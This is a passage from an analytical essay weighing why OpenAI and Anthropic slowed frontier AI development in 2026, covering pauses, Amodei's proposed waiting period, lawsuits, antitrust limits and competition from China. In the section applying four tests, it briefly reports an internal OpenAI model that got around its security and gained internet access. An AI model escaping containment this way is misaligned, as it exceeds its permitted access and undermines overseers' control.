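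The June proposal did not limit how fast companies could develop AI. The new proposal would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic itself would adopt a 14-day wait as an experiment. It had also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work was not far enough along.

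Anthropic's voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the wait Amodei proposes to require by law. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to investor pressure to keep pace with rivals. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival and its progress depended entirely on its newest model, a 90-day wait could use up the whole lead, while a 14-day wait would use up less than a sixth of it.

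The bridging effect would predict this gap. Suppose each of the first 14 days of waiting is worth 3 units to a company, because its researchers find the worst problems early, and each later day is worth 1. If the company waits alone and loses 2 units a day in ground to its rivals, it should stop at 14 days. If a law makes its rivals wait too and the loss falls to 0.5 a day, it should be willing to wait longer. But a company that merely wanted to look responsible might also choose a short wait, so we can't infer its motive from the gap alone.

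Both measures may achieve fairly little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, of how long each measure would delay two milestones.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
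| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median estimates from a model with wide uncertainty. They assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait covers every small improvement to a model.

Under the same model, the six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that smaller experiments would let Anthropic make up some of the delay, "but far from all", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The two views are compatible, because six weeks could matter commercially in a close race and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

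Anthropic took other steps that were probably more expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to safety and security work.

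### Applying the four tests

The timing of OpenAI's pauses suggests that incidents prompted them. The company restricted its models immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, before legislators had time to respond. It paused training again in September after an internal model got around its security and gained internet access, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Members of Congress were promoting an AI Kill Switch Act around the time OpenAI slowed Astra, but the company's framework already required a pause.

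The September endorsements fit a threat of legislation better. They came nine days after Axios reported Sanders's push for a ban and one day after it reported the pleas to keep the House in session. However, a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a dire warning, and companies were still disclosing break-ins. The same series of incidents had alarmed both legislators and executives, as Bhopal did in the chemical industry, so the dates can't show whether the executives were responding to the incidents or to the threat of legislation.

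The companies' explanations mostly omit the threat of legislation. In its August statement, OpenAI cites the break-in, Astra and rapid progress in its research, but doesn't mention a law. Amodei gives only the two technical reasons in his first essay. Both documents were public, and a company that had acted to prevent legislation would have little reason to admit it. Better evidence may come from the current lawsuits and investigations, if judges order the companies to disclose private documents.

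Comparing companies also weakens the case that the threat of legislation was the main cause in August. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same Congress, but only OpenAI paused training. Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Developers in China, whom American bills would not bind in the same way, joined none of these promises. That fits the idea that a threatened law produces restraint, but these developers also hadn't had a break-in like OpenAI's and had different reasons to keep going.

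The five weeks between the blocked bill and the elections offer the best evidence of what happened when the threat weakened. Anthropic kept its September promise and announced in October that METR staff were working inside the company. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, two days after the bill failed. But its own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), describes a pause to improve containment, and its frontier training now runs without live internet access. Neither company acted as if the bill's failure had released it from a promise. However, five weeks is a short time, and both companies knew the upcoming elections could revive the threat.

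The threat of legislation then revived. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but would still need Trump's signature. Anthropic's new restraint became public four weeks after the vote, so the sequence fits the claim. But Amodei had already asked for a slowdown in September, and Anthropic may have decided to delay pretraining before it knew the result. It had also recently announced that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet a threshold in its own safety policy.

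### Lawsuits, staff and money

California and the FTC acted under existing law, which is different from threatening to pass a new one. *California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports that the state filed suit on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) describes an inquiry, begun in the summer, into possible breaches of consumer protection law.

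These actions may have affected the companies more than any bill did. A court can order a company to pay for harm it has already caused without Congress passing a new law. Each new incident would also make it harder to argue that the next was unforeseeable. OpenAI therefore had a strong legal reason to be careful by August. The risk of a lawsuit might explain the August pause, although California did not sue until three months later.

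The FTC inquiry could also make promises harder to break. As with the Do Not Track pledge, the agency could treat it as consumer deception if a company promised a safeguard and secretly dropped it. The company would face much less legal risk if it announced the change first. Amodei also described the 14-day wait as an experiment, which leaves Anthropic free to alter it.

Staff pressure was unusually strong. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, who can leave if they think their employer is reckless. Amodei writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This gives companies a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on Congress. But executives also signed the July statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape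 its wording, so it was not just a revolt by employees.

Anthropic had commercial reasons both for and against slowing down. Some of its investors wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did on 19 November, less than two weeks before announcing the delay. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay, according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors do not seem to have thought the delay would do much damage. Some may have thought caution would protect the company from a worse incident or a harsher law.

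OpenAI gave up more in one respect. Altman announced in September that the company would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. But it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

Incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses, and its own framework explains why it slowed Astra in particular. The threat of legislation probably had more influence on when the industry's leaders spoke together in September and why they signed the accord. Conviction, staff and politics all gave Anthropic reason to adopt its November measures, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered most.

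### Why rivals can't simply agree to stop

A company can delay its own model whenever it likes, but agreeing with a rival that both will delay may break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Good intentions may not excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence for an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. In 1993 the Justice Department turned down drug companies that wanted to police one another's price pledges.

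Companies take less legal risk by agreeing on a common way to test models than by agreeing not to release one before a set date. This may be one reason the White House accord covers auditing but not speed. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Congress could solve the problem by exempting a joint slowdown from antitrust law. It could also impose the same wait on every developer, which would make an agreement unnecessary. An administration's promise not to prosecute would give less protection, because state governments and private companies can also bring antitrust cases.

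A law would therefore do more for these companies than it would have done for Microsoft or Amazon when they stopped selling facial recognition to police. It would make a joint slowdown legal, as well as assuring each company that its rivals would be bound. This makes the bridging effect more plausible for AI than for most of the earlier cases. The lack of such a law also gives companies an excuse to wait. Altman rejected that excuse in September, when he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

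### Competition from China

An American law could make rival American developers slow down together, but it could not bind Chinese developers. Amodei accepts this limit and argues that if democratic countries slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create serious national security risks. By that reasoning, if the lead were six months, a law could safely delay American development by about six months at most, however strictly it was enforced.

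Sacks and others in Silicon Valley think that even this concedes too much. Chinese companies were already close behind with models that anyone can download, and Berkowitz found no sign of a similar slowdown movement in China. The facial recognition pauses partly support the objection, because they left other suppliers free to sell.

Amodei proposes combining a modest slowdown with limits on China's access to advanced chips. He also argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Lifland thinks this is too optimistic because he expects making advanced AI safe to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible while trying hard to negotiate with China. If those talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

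The two disagree about how much a short delay can improve safety. A national law might be enough if researchers need only another year or two to solve the main problems, as Amodei hopes. If they need much longer, a threat from Congress would apply to too few developers, even if all those it applied to believed it.

### Did the companies want to avoid a law or write it?

Some critics suspect that the companies promised restraint to prevent regulation. The accord is the best evidence for this view. On the day a mandatory bill failed, six companies accepted controls that they would largely run themselves, and they had until the end of the year to hire an auditor. They also chose the word "pacing", which is a vaguer commitment than "pausing" because a company can claim to be pacing as long as it could have gone faster.

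Sacks suspects almost the opposite, that leading companies want regulation because it would help them. His suspicion also has some merit. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost its rivals more. A company with billions of dollars could also afford mandatory testing more easily than a new one could, although Amodei's June proposal would cover only models trained with a large amount of computing power.

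The details of Amodei's requests count against both suspicions in Anthropic's case. He asks for a longer wait than the one Anthropic had chosen for itself, which would be surprising from a company trying to avoid a law. A company trying to write a comfortable law would probably want it to override stricter state laws and protect the company from lawsuits. But Amodei, as quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and doesn't think compliance with a federal law should shield a company from liability.

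Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with those proposals but still criticizes Anthropic. He argues that by staying at the front of the race to set an example, the company encourages its rivals to race too. Asking for a law doesn't remove that problem if Anthropic keeps advancing quickly until the law is in place.

The evidence about OpenAI is less clear. Altman welcomed a federal framework for safety standards, and on 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But the company had opposed California's SB 1047. It may sincerely want federal rules, want them mainly as an alternative to stricter state ones, or both.

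Sacks proposed a fair test of the companies: whether they would slow down before anyone made them. By December, OpenAI had paused some of its training twice, and Anthropic had delayed a model though no incident had forced it to. Both had done more than we would expect if they were only electioneering, since Anthropic announced its delay after the election. Neither had yet slowed down for as long as Amodei wants the law to require.
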